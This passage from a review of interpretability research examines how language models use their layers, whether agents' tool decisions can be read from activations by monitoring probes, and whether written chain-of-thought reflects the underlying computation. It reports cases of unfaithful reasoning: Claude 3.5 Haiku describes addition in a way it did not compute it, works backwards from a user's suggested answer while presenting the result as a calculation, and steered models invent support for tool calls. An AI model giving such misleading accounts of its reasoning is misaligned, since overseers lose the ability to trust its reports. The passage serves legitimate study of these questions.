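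The study tested 29 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller ones, the logit lens showed accuracy starting to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. These models also got many answers wrong, so they may not have been working through the steps. In four larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones.

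Causal patching showed that information about a changed word moved to other tokens at a lower layer when the story was longer. In longer stories about siblings, it also reached the final token at a lower layer, but this second effect disappeared when the stories contained more varied relations. Pretrained models may therefore use more layers on long chains partly by starting earlier. Effective depth would not capture this, because it measures only the layer at which computation ends and refinement begins.

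The lens also showed that the last layers can lose a correct answer. On ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy reached 50 percent at intermediate layers but was only 10 percent at the end, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. Its training had taught it to expect a different format, which may explain the drop. In such cases, the model had worked out more than its text shows.

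Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, the models' answers about longer stories settled at later layers, especially in the bigger models. When they used LoRA, which here trained a small set of added weights in the attention steps, the lens showed no such difference. After both kinds of training, however, patching showed that the models used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

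The models with fully updated weights showed the clearest adaptation, but they could no longer predict ordinary text, and they did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, which were longer than any in their training. The LoRA models handled the longer stories, and most of them could still predict ordinary text competently. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model needs some of its layers for basic language processing, which leaves fewer for long chains of reasoning.

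### Easy and hard tokens

Depth use can vary from word to word within a single answer, even if it doesn't vary between easy and hard problems. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to four older models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. On average, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at around layer 20.

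Names and other facts that span several tokens showed a similar difference. When a fact took three tokens to write, the first token emerged at around layer 27 in Pythia, the second at 20 and the third at 12. In a sentence about the location of the Statue of Liberty, the model has to identify New York City before it can write "New", but once it has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict.

Common words arrive early partly because the early predictions are guesses. At the first layer, Pythia's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third at the last layer. About 80 percent of these early guesses changed in later layers. If an early guess of "the" happens to be right, it looks like a computation that finished early.

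Because the tuned lens can predict an answer before the model has computed it, an experiment that didn't depend on the lens gives stronger evidence. While Pythia answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers replaced its vector at one layer with a vector from a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative. Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. On this task, Pythia had apparently worked out which answers were allowed by the time it reached about the middle of the network, and it used the second half to choose among them rather than to refine a choice it had already made.

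*When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, also found that predictions settled in later layers on harder tasks. The study doesn't involve language, but it shows that a network's answers can settle at different depths even when it runs every layer.

### Layers that average out errors

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer of Pythia-410m turned a token's vector, and the results may explain why deeper models take smaller steps. For 99.6 percent of tokens, the middle layers each turned the vector by a similar small angle. The other 0.4 percent had vectors that stopped turning early, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents.

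The angle per layer in Pythia models shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The additions of neighbouring layers also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which would be odd if the layers were successive steps along a smooth path. Liu and colleagues propose that many layers make similar estimates with different errors, and that adding the estimates averages out the errors.

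Averaging would make the depth-dependent part of the prediction error inversely proportional to the number of layers, so going from 40 to 80 layers would halve it. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 results from an earlier series of models and found that this part of the error was inversely proportional to depth raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. That is consistent with averaging, though they acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

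The vector turning by a similar amount at each layer is consistent with the differences between easy and hard tokens. A word can become the top prediction at layer 5 and remain the top prediction while later layers continue to change the vector.

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why layers become so similar. In small artificial models, they found that standard attention lets each layer select the relevant parts of the context on its own, so additional layers mainly reduce error by averaging. But their main design favoured averaging from the start, because every layer received the same unchanging context and couldn't build on another layer's changes to it. They report similar signs in more realistic designs, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for large models.

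If neighbouring layers mostly make independent estimates, they should work without each other's output. *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* tested this by running consecutive pairs of layers in Llama 2 7B at the same time, so that neither layer in a pair could use the other's output. Average accuracy fell by only 1.5 percent.

Removing layers altogether is riskier. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even a few can ruin long written reasoning while leaving scores on knowledge tests stable. The damaged models got stuck in loops and reconsidered their work less often. Small errors may build up over a long text. If the damage gave each token a 1 in 1,000 chance of derailing the reasoning, this would happen in 0.1 percent of one-token answers but about 86 percent of 2,000-token answers. Late layers that only refine each token could therefore still be essential to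 the reasoning as a whole.

Even with averaging, a model with many similar layers could still carry out a few steps in order. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups that do different work, with averaging inside each group. When Pythia-12b completed "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers seemed to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group extracted "Seattle".

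### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the studies compared different things. Csordás and Hu and their colleagues asked whether a harder problem shifts the overall pattern of layer use. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* compared individual tokens, and differences between tokens can disappear in an average. If ten tokens in a 200-token answer each needed five extra layers, the average would rise by only a quarter of a layer. A harder problem might also need more written steps without any single step being harder.

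The results also depend on the measure used. Curth and colleagues repeated some of the older measurements, including the cosine, on their family stories. In pretrained models, these gave mixed results that were inconsistent between model families, even though the lens and patching had shown adaptation on the same task. After fine-tuning, the cosine also showed a clear difference between short and long stories. The older measures can apparently detect a strong effect but may miss a weak one.

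Training explains much of the remaining variation. Models adapted their layer use most when they were trained for a single task, either from scratch or by updating all their weights. In general-purpose models, the evidence suggests that depth varies considerably from token to token but differs by a few layers at most between easy and hard problems.

### What a fixed profile would mean for the written reasoning

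If a model used its layers in the same way on every problem, it could extend a chain of reasoning only by writing more. Csordás and colleagues describe chain-of-thought as a way to combine in the text the intermediate results that the layers fail to combine. The text would then better reflect how much computation the model did, because a short answer to a hard question couldn't be the result of unusually deep computation. It would still be an imperfect record, since models also write at length when they are stuck.

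A fixed profile would also weaken the black-box argument, which assumes that readers can't infer layer use from the text. Researchers could measure the profile once and apply it to everything the model wrote afterwards. Variation between tokens would be partly predictable too, because a reader can see whether a token is "the", a noun or the last part of a name. Shifts of a few layers on harder problems would be more difficult to infer. Because training changes depth use, a profile measured on one model may not apply to another. All the language models in these studies have public weights, so the findings may not apply to the closed models behind many commercial agents.

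Even a model with a fixed profile may not write out every step it needs. Csordás and colleagues point out that models learn when to write out steps from text in which people often omit them. Scientific papers, for example, rarely show their arithmetic. A model trained on such papers may skip the same steps, and then has to do them in its layers or get them wrong.

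## Layer use inside agents that work over several turns

The studies in the previous section gave a model one question at a time. An agent's input grows with every turn, and the model has to keep track of what it has done, read what its tools returned and choose the next action. If this uses more layers than answering a single question, a depth profile measured on single questions would be wrong for agents.

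### What an agent's log contains

The program that runs an agent usually logs the thoughts, tool calls and observations but not the activations, partly because activations take up far more space. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vectors after all 48 layers take up about 197 kilobytes per token, so a trajectory of 20,000 tokens would need almost 4 gigabytes. The text of the same trajectory takes up roughly 80 kilobytes.

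Software is another reason. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) studied tool-calling errors in 18 models. At the time, vLLM, a widely used program for running models quickly, gave access only to the last layer's vectors, so the researchers used it to produce the tool calls and then ran the finished text through other software that exposes every layer. They still saved only the final token's vector at every fifth layer.

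Recomputing activations later also requires knowing exactly what the model read at each turn. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) point out in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard chat templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning from the prompt, so the log may contain a thought from turn 1 that no layer processes at turn 4.

### Reading a tool decision before the agent acts

A log is least informative when an agent should have used a tool and didn't. If an agent at a bank gives a company's debt from memory instead of looking it up, the log contains a confident answer and no tool call. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to catch such errors by reading the model's activations just before it acts. Their method has four steps:

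1. They run the model on the text up to the decision, leaving out whatever it wrote at that step.
2. At a few chosen layers, they average the vectors of the last 32 tokens.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, converts each average into a long list of features. Most are zero for any given text, and ideally each responds to one recognisable thing, such as passwords.
4. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability that the step needs a tool. Another probe classifies the next tool call as low, medium or high risk.

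Tatsat and Shater of Barclays trained the probes on multi-step traces from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on held-out traces. The guessing rows are calculated from the number of steps in each class.

| Prediction | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: probe on features | 75.3 | 71.4 |
| Tool needed: probe on the vectors themselves | 81.8 | 81.0 |
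| Tool needed: always guessing "yes" | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Risk: probe on features | 90.3 | 88.5 |
| Risk: always guessing "low" | 88.8 | 86.7 |

The activations clearly carry information about whether the step needs a tool. The risk figures are less impressive than they look, because almost nine in ten tool calls were low-risk. Still, the risk probe identified 49 of GPT-OSS's 69 high-risk calls, all of which a monitor that always guessed "low" would miss. Probes on the activation vectors themselves were more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater prefer features because an auditor can look up which ones caused a warning.

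In replays of held-out traces, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2 percent of the steps that needed one. The probe had flagged about three quarters of these failures, which a log would show only later, if at all. It flagged a similar share of all steps that needed a tool, so it detected the need about as often when the model failed to call one as when it did. It also wrongly flagged 23 percent of the steps that needed no tool.

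The probes were less convincing on a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where Tatsat and Shater used them without retraining. The GPT-OSS probe agreed with the reference answers 87.7 percent of the time, and the Gemma probe 77.7 percent. But the error rates they report for the two models imply that about 88 percent of the steps needed a tool, so always predicting "tool needed" would have done about as well as the GPT-OSS probe and better than the Gemma probe.

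Their evidence about layers is also limited. Of the 20 features that mattered most to the GPT-OSS tool-need probe, 13 came from layer 23, the highest of the six layers they read. They take this as a sign that the model encodes the decision late. However, the labels of the top features include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which describe the text of the request. The probe may simply recognise the kinds of request that usually need a tool.

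A classifier that reads only the text might recognise them too. Tatsat and Shater don't test one, so we can't tell how much their probe adds to a careful reading of the log. They did test which features the probe relies on, and removing the top ten changed its prediction in 4 of 10 cases. They acknowledge that this doesn't show what the model relies on when it acts.

### Whether the decision comes before the written reasoning

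If a model settles on an action before it writes its first thought, the thought can't have produced the decision. Several groups have looked for such early decisions in tool use.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 environments with tasks ranging from adding 20 and 20 to finding the determinant of a 5 × 5 matrix. They counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. A probe on the vectors at the last token of the prompt predicted whether a task needed a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

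When Sun and colleagues asked the models to consider first whether they needed a tool, the probe was also more accurate than what the models wrote. The instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the tasks from 79.5 to 31.2 percent, because the model announced tool calls in its written reasoning and then never made a valid one.

These results concern whether the model needs a tool, not whether it will call one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict the call itself in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first token of reasoning, their best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The signal was strongest in the middle and late layers. It weakened early in the reasoning but was nearly perfect by the end. The early and final readings agreed in more than 80 percent of cases.

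They then steered the models by adding a vector to the residual stream. This vector is the average activation before a tool call minus the average before a direct answer. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play the song. With steering, it writes reasoning that justifies setting the volume to 100, then does so.

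At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Steering with a vector for an unrelated distinction changed no decisions. The written reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. On one benchmark, two other language models judged cases in which steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into calling a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those they found that the reasoning contained invented support for the call.

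This is good evidence that a model can write reasoning that justifies a decision without having caused it. It is weaker evidence that the model decides before it reasons, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote. The flips may have come from the vector's effect during the reasoning rather than from the model's state beforehand.

Two other studies found that some decisions do form during the reasoning. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) looked for signs that Qwen3-4B was about to make an unnecessary tool call. The signal's average precision (1 is perfect) rose from 0.083 at the end of the prompt to 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. Signs of another kind of error were already strong before the reasoning began.

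*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that must decide whether to intervene. When the model answered without written reasoning, a probe on the prompt's activations predicted the decision almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). When the model reasoned first, the activations revealed little more about the decision than the text did until near the end of the reasoning, when the AUROC rose to 0.976. So the layers can compute the same kind of decision before the model writes anything or only as it writes, depending on whether it reasons in text.

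*Why2Speak* also compares its probe with a text baseline, which Tatsat and Shater do not do. On the prompts where the probe scored 0.997, the baseline scored only 0.621, so the activations added a great deal. In other cases, the text is a good predictor of what the model will do. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that changing one verb in a request, such as "write" to "discuss", reliably changes whether the model calls a tool. The instructions and tool descriptions around the request make the model more likely to call a tool, and verbs of analysis suppress that tendency. Someone who knew this could predict some tool calls without access to the layers.

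### Cui and Luo's comparison between turns

Cui and Luo asked the broader question of whether models use more of their layers as an agent's task goes on. They expected that models would.

The seed problems came from three collections: EDR-200 for research, SWE-Gym for programming and TableLLM for questions about tables. A Minimax model turned these into complete trajectories. The analysis then covered four mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and Minimax-M2.

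Three of these models therefore didn't act as agents in the study. The researchers recorded what each model's layers did as it processed a transcript of another model's work. Using the same text for every model makes them easier to compare, but some of that text may be unlike anything Qwen or GLM would have written.

The main example is a single programming trajectory processed by Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Cui and Luo skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added. In turn 1, most of the effects were small and limited to nearby layers. By turn 4, skipping a layer had large effects on many later layers, including distant ones.

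Cui and Luo also skipped a layer for all tokens up to a chosen point and measured how much the predictions after that point changed. In turn 1, the middle and late layers had little influence, much as in Csordás and colleagues' experiments on single questions. In turn 4, roughly layers 10 to 45 of 48 had much more influence. Cui and Luo conclude that agents use more layers, and deeper ones, as the context grows.

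The paper reports two checks. The first repeated the layer-skipping analysis on two separate subsets of trajectories drawn from all three kinds of task, and both showed the same change between turn 1 and turn 4. This makes it unlikely that the main example is a fluke, although the paper doesn't give the size of the subsets. The second compared Minimax and Qwen3 on trajectories that Minimax had generated. Both models showed the change, so the change isn't just a model's response to its own writing style.

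### Longer input or deeper computation

Neither check separates turn number from input length, because the input is longer at turn 4 than at turn 1 in both subsets and for both models.

This matters because Cui and Luo report the largest effect over all positions, and that maximum tends to rise with input length. The input at turn 4 also begins with the entire input from turn 1. Since the computation at each position can't depend on later text, those first positions give the same effects in both turns. The largest effect for any pair of layers therefore can't be smaller in turn 4 than in turn 1, whatever the model does with the new text.

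This holds if the maximum is over individual tokens, as in the method that Cui and Luo adapted from Csordás and colleagues. Cui and Luo's formula is ambiguous because it uses the same symbol for the position where the skipping starts and the position over which they take the maximum. If they instead measured the change over the whole text at once, the effects could shrink from one turn to the next, and the length bias would be weaker.

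The second measurement may not have this bias, but the paper gives no formula for it, so it's unclear whether it averages over the later tokens or takes a maximum again. Repetition in the text could also explain the result. By turn 4 of a programming task, much of the new text repeats file names, variables and error messages from earlier turns. Skipping a layer in the earlier text would make those repetitions harder to predict, even if the model were only copying. A long, repetitive document might show the same pattern with no agent involved.

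A length-matched control, such as a long irrelevant text before the first turn, would settle much of this. Cui and Luo don't include one or report how long the turns were. Their results are compatible with progressive recruitment of layers but don't establish it. None of the other agent studies discussed here repeats the comparison between turns.

### Changes of sign in the cosine

Extra length wouldn't automatically push the cosine comparison in one direction, because it doesn't take a maximum. Cui and Luo compared turn 1 with turn 5 in the two Qwen3 models. In turn 1, most layers had a fairly steady positive cosine, which they interpret as layers strengthening what the residual stream already contains. By turn 5, the sign changed often from one layer to the next, especially in the middle and late layers, which they interpret as evidence that later turns require repeated correction.

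The paper doesn't report how many more sign changes there were or how large the swings were. A layer's cosine changes sign if it moves from 0.01 to −0.01, even though the layer is doing almost the same thing. The earlier caution about overlapping features also applies here.

The text also differs between turns. *Agent-Omit* (2026) counted the tokens of a Qwen3-8B agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Observations made up 52.2 percent of the tokens, thoughts 45.1 percent and actions 2.7 percent. The agent wrote most of its thoughts in the early turns, while observations continued to accumulate. If Cui and Luo's trajectories have a similar mix, a turn-5 average contains a larger share of tool output than a turn-1 average. The change in the cosine might then come from reading search results or program output rather than from correcting a plan.

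Cui and Luo could have tested this by separating the three kinds of token, but they report no such comparison. Their study therefore doesn't relate the written reasoning to depth, because it treats thoughts and web pages alike as text that the layers process. Actions matter most to anyone supervising the agent, but they barely affect the average. With the mix of tokens in *Agent-Omit*, the overall average would rise by only about a quarter of a layer if every action token settled ten layers later than all the others.

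### The gap between construction and refinement

Cui and Luo also calculated effective depth with the three measures that Hu and colleagues used on single questions. The cosine measure marks the last sustained change from negative to positive, which they take as the end of "construction", the phase in which the model forms the representations it needs. The two logit lens measures mark where the prediction begins to resemble the final one. The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers for research, programming and tables, in that order.

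| Model | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.40 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.40 / 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.98 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.28 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| Minimax-M2 | 0.26 / 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.89 / 0.90 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

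The caption defines each ratio as the layer number plus one, divided by the number of layers, but the printed values fit a division without the added one. The difference is only about 2 percent of the network's depth.

In Qwen3, construction ends at layer 19 or 20 of 48 as measured by the cosine, while the output settles at layers 44 to 47 as measured by the lens. Cui and Luo call this a gap between construction and refinement, in which the model establishes the general direction early but needs its deep layers to stabilise the exact output. They suggest that precise tool calls require this late refinement, unlike standard tasks, where they say saturation occurs early.

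Late settling also occurs outside agents. On school mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues got similar lens values for Qwen2.5-14B, which also has 48 layers. The gap is wider in Qwen3 mainly because the cosine measure gives layer 19 or 20 instead of 30. The agent tasks might explain that difference, but so might comparing a mixture-of-experts model with an older dense one. Telling these explanations apart would require results for the same models on single questions, which Cui and Luo don't have.

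The table isn't split by turn either, so it can't support the claim that models use deeper layers as a trajectory goes on. It suggests that training for long written reasoning makes little difference to layer use. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 never differ by more than one layer, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' findings for Qwen2.5 models and their long-reasoning counterparts. But both Qwen3 versions processed the same Minimax text, so the result doesn't cover reasoning that the Thinking model wrote itself.

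Minimax-M2's overlap values look like a measurement failure. The overlap doesn't reach its threshold until layer 62, the last one, where the two predictions are identical by definition. Either the last layer changes most of the likely tokens, or the logit lens can't decode this model's middle layers. A tuned lens would help distinguish these possibilities.

GLM-4.5-Air is the most unusual case. By the cosine, construction ends at layer 13 of 46 in research tasks but at layer 34 in programming and table tasks. The model has a shared expert that runs for every token and other experts that are selected separately for each token. Cui and Luo suggest that the difference may arise because research relies more on the shared expert and specialised tasks rely more on the others. They acknowledge that testing this would require examining which experts the model used.

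The measure itself could also produce a jump of 21 layers. If the cosine stays just above zero from layer 13 onwards in one task but dips just below zero around layer 33 in another, the "last lasting change" moves by 20 layers even though the curves are nearly the same. GLM's programming results also undermine the idea that construction and refinement are successive phases, because the KL divergence falls below half its maximum at layer 32, two layers before construction supposedly ends.

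### Agent studies with closer controls

Comparing one turn of an agent's run with another is difficult because so much changes at once. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, when they studied a common error in web agents. In 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions on live websites, their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, tried to use something that wasn't on the page, such as a search box.

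A probe at layer 18 of 28 could predict the error before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering the model at layer 17 as it began to name the page element corrected 85 percent of the errors and spoiled 7 percent of the valid actions. But when Aghzal and colleagues changed the format of the list of possible actions, the probe became much less accurate and steering much less effective. The probe had apparently learned something about the format as well as the error.

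They also couldn't trace the error to a few layers. Their best attempt strengthened the attention steps at layer 22 and weakened the feed-forward steps at layers 22 to 24, which fixed only 8.9 percent of the errors. So a decision can be easy to read at one layer even when many layers contribute to it. The same caution applies to the results of Tatsat and Shater and of Esakkiraja and colleagues, because the layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily where the model makes the decision.

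Activation patching would normally help, but it requires two runs that differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the page element that the agent had correctly chosen. This produced the error in only 38 percent of cases, and the two runs diverged after one step. They conclude that no two steps of an agent's run share a comparable baseline. Turn 1 and turn 4 in Cui and Luo's trajectories differ in the same uncontrolled way.

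Mouseli and Moayedi solved the problem by giving up realistic tasks. Their agent archives files in a small file system, where it may move only unlocked files. The first message lists every lock's state. Later messages identify a file whose lock has been switched but don't give its new state, so the agent has to work that out from the history. The researchers could copy a history, change one lock's starting state and compare two otherwise identical prompts.

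When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before each command, at most 2.3 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 22.8 percent without reasoning. In short runs, keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered the rate by only half a percentage point if the model also reasoned at the current turn. In runs twice as long, it lowered the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent.

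The content of the reasoning mattered, since dots of the same length didn't help. Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped the reasoning between histories that differed in one lock. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, but never when given its reasoning for the locked version. In this task, the written reasoning strongly influenced the action, whereas in the steering experiments the text often justified a choice that the researchers had imposed.

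They then used patching to see where the decision came from when the model wrote no reasoning, replacing vectors from the unlocked history with vectors from the locked one. At layer 20, this recovered up to 57 percent of the difference in the probability of moving the file, measured on a logarithmic scale. When they asked the model whether the file was locked, its answer depended mainly on the vectors at the question. In another set of cases, where the file's lock had been switched but both the answer and the action followed its old state, patching the history at layer 20 recovered 81 percent of the difference in the action.

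A layer can therefore strongly influence what an agent does while carrying outdated information. A probe or a direct question may show what the model can report about a file without showing what its next command depends on. Mouseli and Moayedi patched only the runs without written reasoning, so their experiment identifies a layer that matters when the agent acts directly, but not the layers that turn a written thought into an action.

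## Tracing single computations and comparing them with the text

Copying vectors between two runs can show that a layer matters, as it did for the agent with the locked files, but not what the layer computes. For some prompts, researchers can now trace the steps between the input and the next token and compare them with what the model writes.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. The model works on the sum along parallel paths and then combines the results:

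1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a total of roughly 92.
2. Another path finds the last digit. The model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The estimate can be rough, because the neighbouring candidates are 85 and 105. The method also needs no separate step for carrying the 1, since the estimate already covers the tens.

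When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it gave the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Nothing in training forces a model's explanation of addition to match how it adds. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add separately, through whatever weight changes produce correct answers.

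This account is clearly false, but it isn't a chain-of-thought. The model wrote it after the answer, so it couldn't have helped produce the answer. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it might have used those words to work out the answer.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* also traces addition but describes it differently. The model it studies represents each number as positions on several circles and adds the positions on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, the model computes the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. The circle for 10 gives the sum's last digit, as Haiku's last-digit path does. The two models may add differently, or the two research teams may be describing similar arithmetic in different terms.

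### How attribution graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues traced the addition with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token. They build it as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's feed-forward steps. It contains 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. They run a prompt through the original model and copy its attention patterns, which they treat as fixed.
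3. Wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's, they add an error node that makes up the difference.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one.
5. They remove the features and connections that contribute little, and group related features by hand.

The contribution in step 4 is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight of the connection from s to t

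Fixing the attention patterns makes a feature's total input the sum of these contributions. If the feature for "say Austin" receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and −1 from everything else, its total input is 4.

These numbers are invented, but the features come from a real graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut and two-step reasoning at the same time.

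A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues test the graph's predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step it never wrote down.

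The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. Their error nodes have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

The graphs also leave out much of the information about layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward output of every later layer. If ten layers in the original model strengthen the representation of Texas one after another, the graph can show this as one feature with one connection to the answer. The two steps from Dallas to Austin could therefore take a few layers or most of the network.

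### Plans and hints that don't appear in the text

A model can select a word well before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. The researchers found such plans in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model used to trace its computation may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

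They also traced written reasoning on three versions of an arithmetic problem. When the problem involved the square root of 0.64, the model wrote 0.8, and the graph showed it using the fact that the square root of 64 is 8. When the problem involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily work out, it wrote a value, but the graph showed no sign that it had calculated it.

In the third version, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which would give 4 when multiplied by 5 in the next step. The graph showed that the model reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer, although its text presented the number as the result of a calculation.

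The three responses look equally orderly on the page. A reader could doubt the cosine because nobody would expect a language model to know it, but only the graph shows where the 0.8 came from. We can't tell from three examples how common each case is.

### Whether the answer exists before the reasoning

Larger experiments have to give up some of this detail. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of small problems with the same structure, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model writes B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. Every value is a single digit.

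They trained a separate linear probe for each token position and layer to read the value of each variable. Each probe learned from 10,000 problems and faced 2,000 new ones, with no equation appearing in both sets. On the problem type above, the results for nine models from 3 to 34 billion parameters were:

| Variable | Best probe before the written reasoning | Best probe during it |
|---|---|---|
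| B, which takes one step | 29 to 67 percent | 95 to 100 percent |
| A, which takes two steps | 18 to 26 percent | 93 to 100 percent |

The probes therefore mostly could not read the final answer before the model began to write. Each value became readable a few tokens before it appeared in the text. In a version with an unnecessary third variable, no probe read that variable's value with more than 44 percent accuracy, so the model apparently did not compute it.

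A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so Kudo and colleagues also patched in vectors from other problems, four layers and one equation at a time. Patching the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while patching the original problem had little effect. Similarly, the intermediate value that Qwen2.5-7B wrote, "B = 5", depended on the "B = 2 + 3" it had just copied out and hardly at all on the same equation in the problem. Probes could read B from the problem about half the time, so the model had partly worked out B in advance but made little use of it. Outside the Qwen family, the problem had a weak effect on this value.

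They conclude that the written reasoning is faithful in this setting, which is reasonable for the order in which the values appear but not for how the model adds 2 and 3. A model could write all its steps in the order it computes them and still do each sum in a way its text doesn't describe, as Haiku does with 36 and 59.

The result also depends on the task. Kudo and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Kyle Cox in which a probe at the end of the prompt could predict a model's answers to yes-or-no sports questions before the model wrote any reasoning. The same method struggled on logical deduction. Sports questions need recall more than calculation, so the model can often answer them in one forward pass. The tool decisions that Esakkiraja and colleagues detected in 2026, before the first token of reasoning, may be similar, since a model can choose between two options by recognising a familiar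 kind of request.

A correct answer can also appear inside the model without reaching the text. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value, Kudo and colleagues often found that the probe had decoded the correct one at an earlier token.

### Taking vectors from a failed attempt

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked in models' hidden states for answers that the written reasoning had failed to reach. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K twice, once asking for steps and once asking for only the answer. They then took the vector at one token and one layer of the step-by-step run, put it in the same layer at the last token of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue.

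Llama solved 84.6 percent of the problems with steps and 8.7 percent without. At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5 percent of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that Llama got wrong with steps. For Qwen, at least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.7 percent.

Near-perfect recovery is less surprising given how many patches Mehrafarin and colleagues tried. They patched about half the layers for every token of the written reasoning, which would mean about 2,400 patches for a 32-layer model and 150 tokens. On average, roughly a quarter of Llama's individual patches worked.

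It also isn't clear that the vectors contained the solution. The patched model often writes out reasoning despite the instruction not to, so a vector might only need to carry the habit of working step by step. Several of the results fit this explanation:

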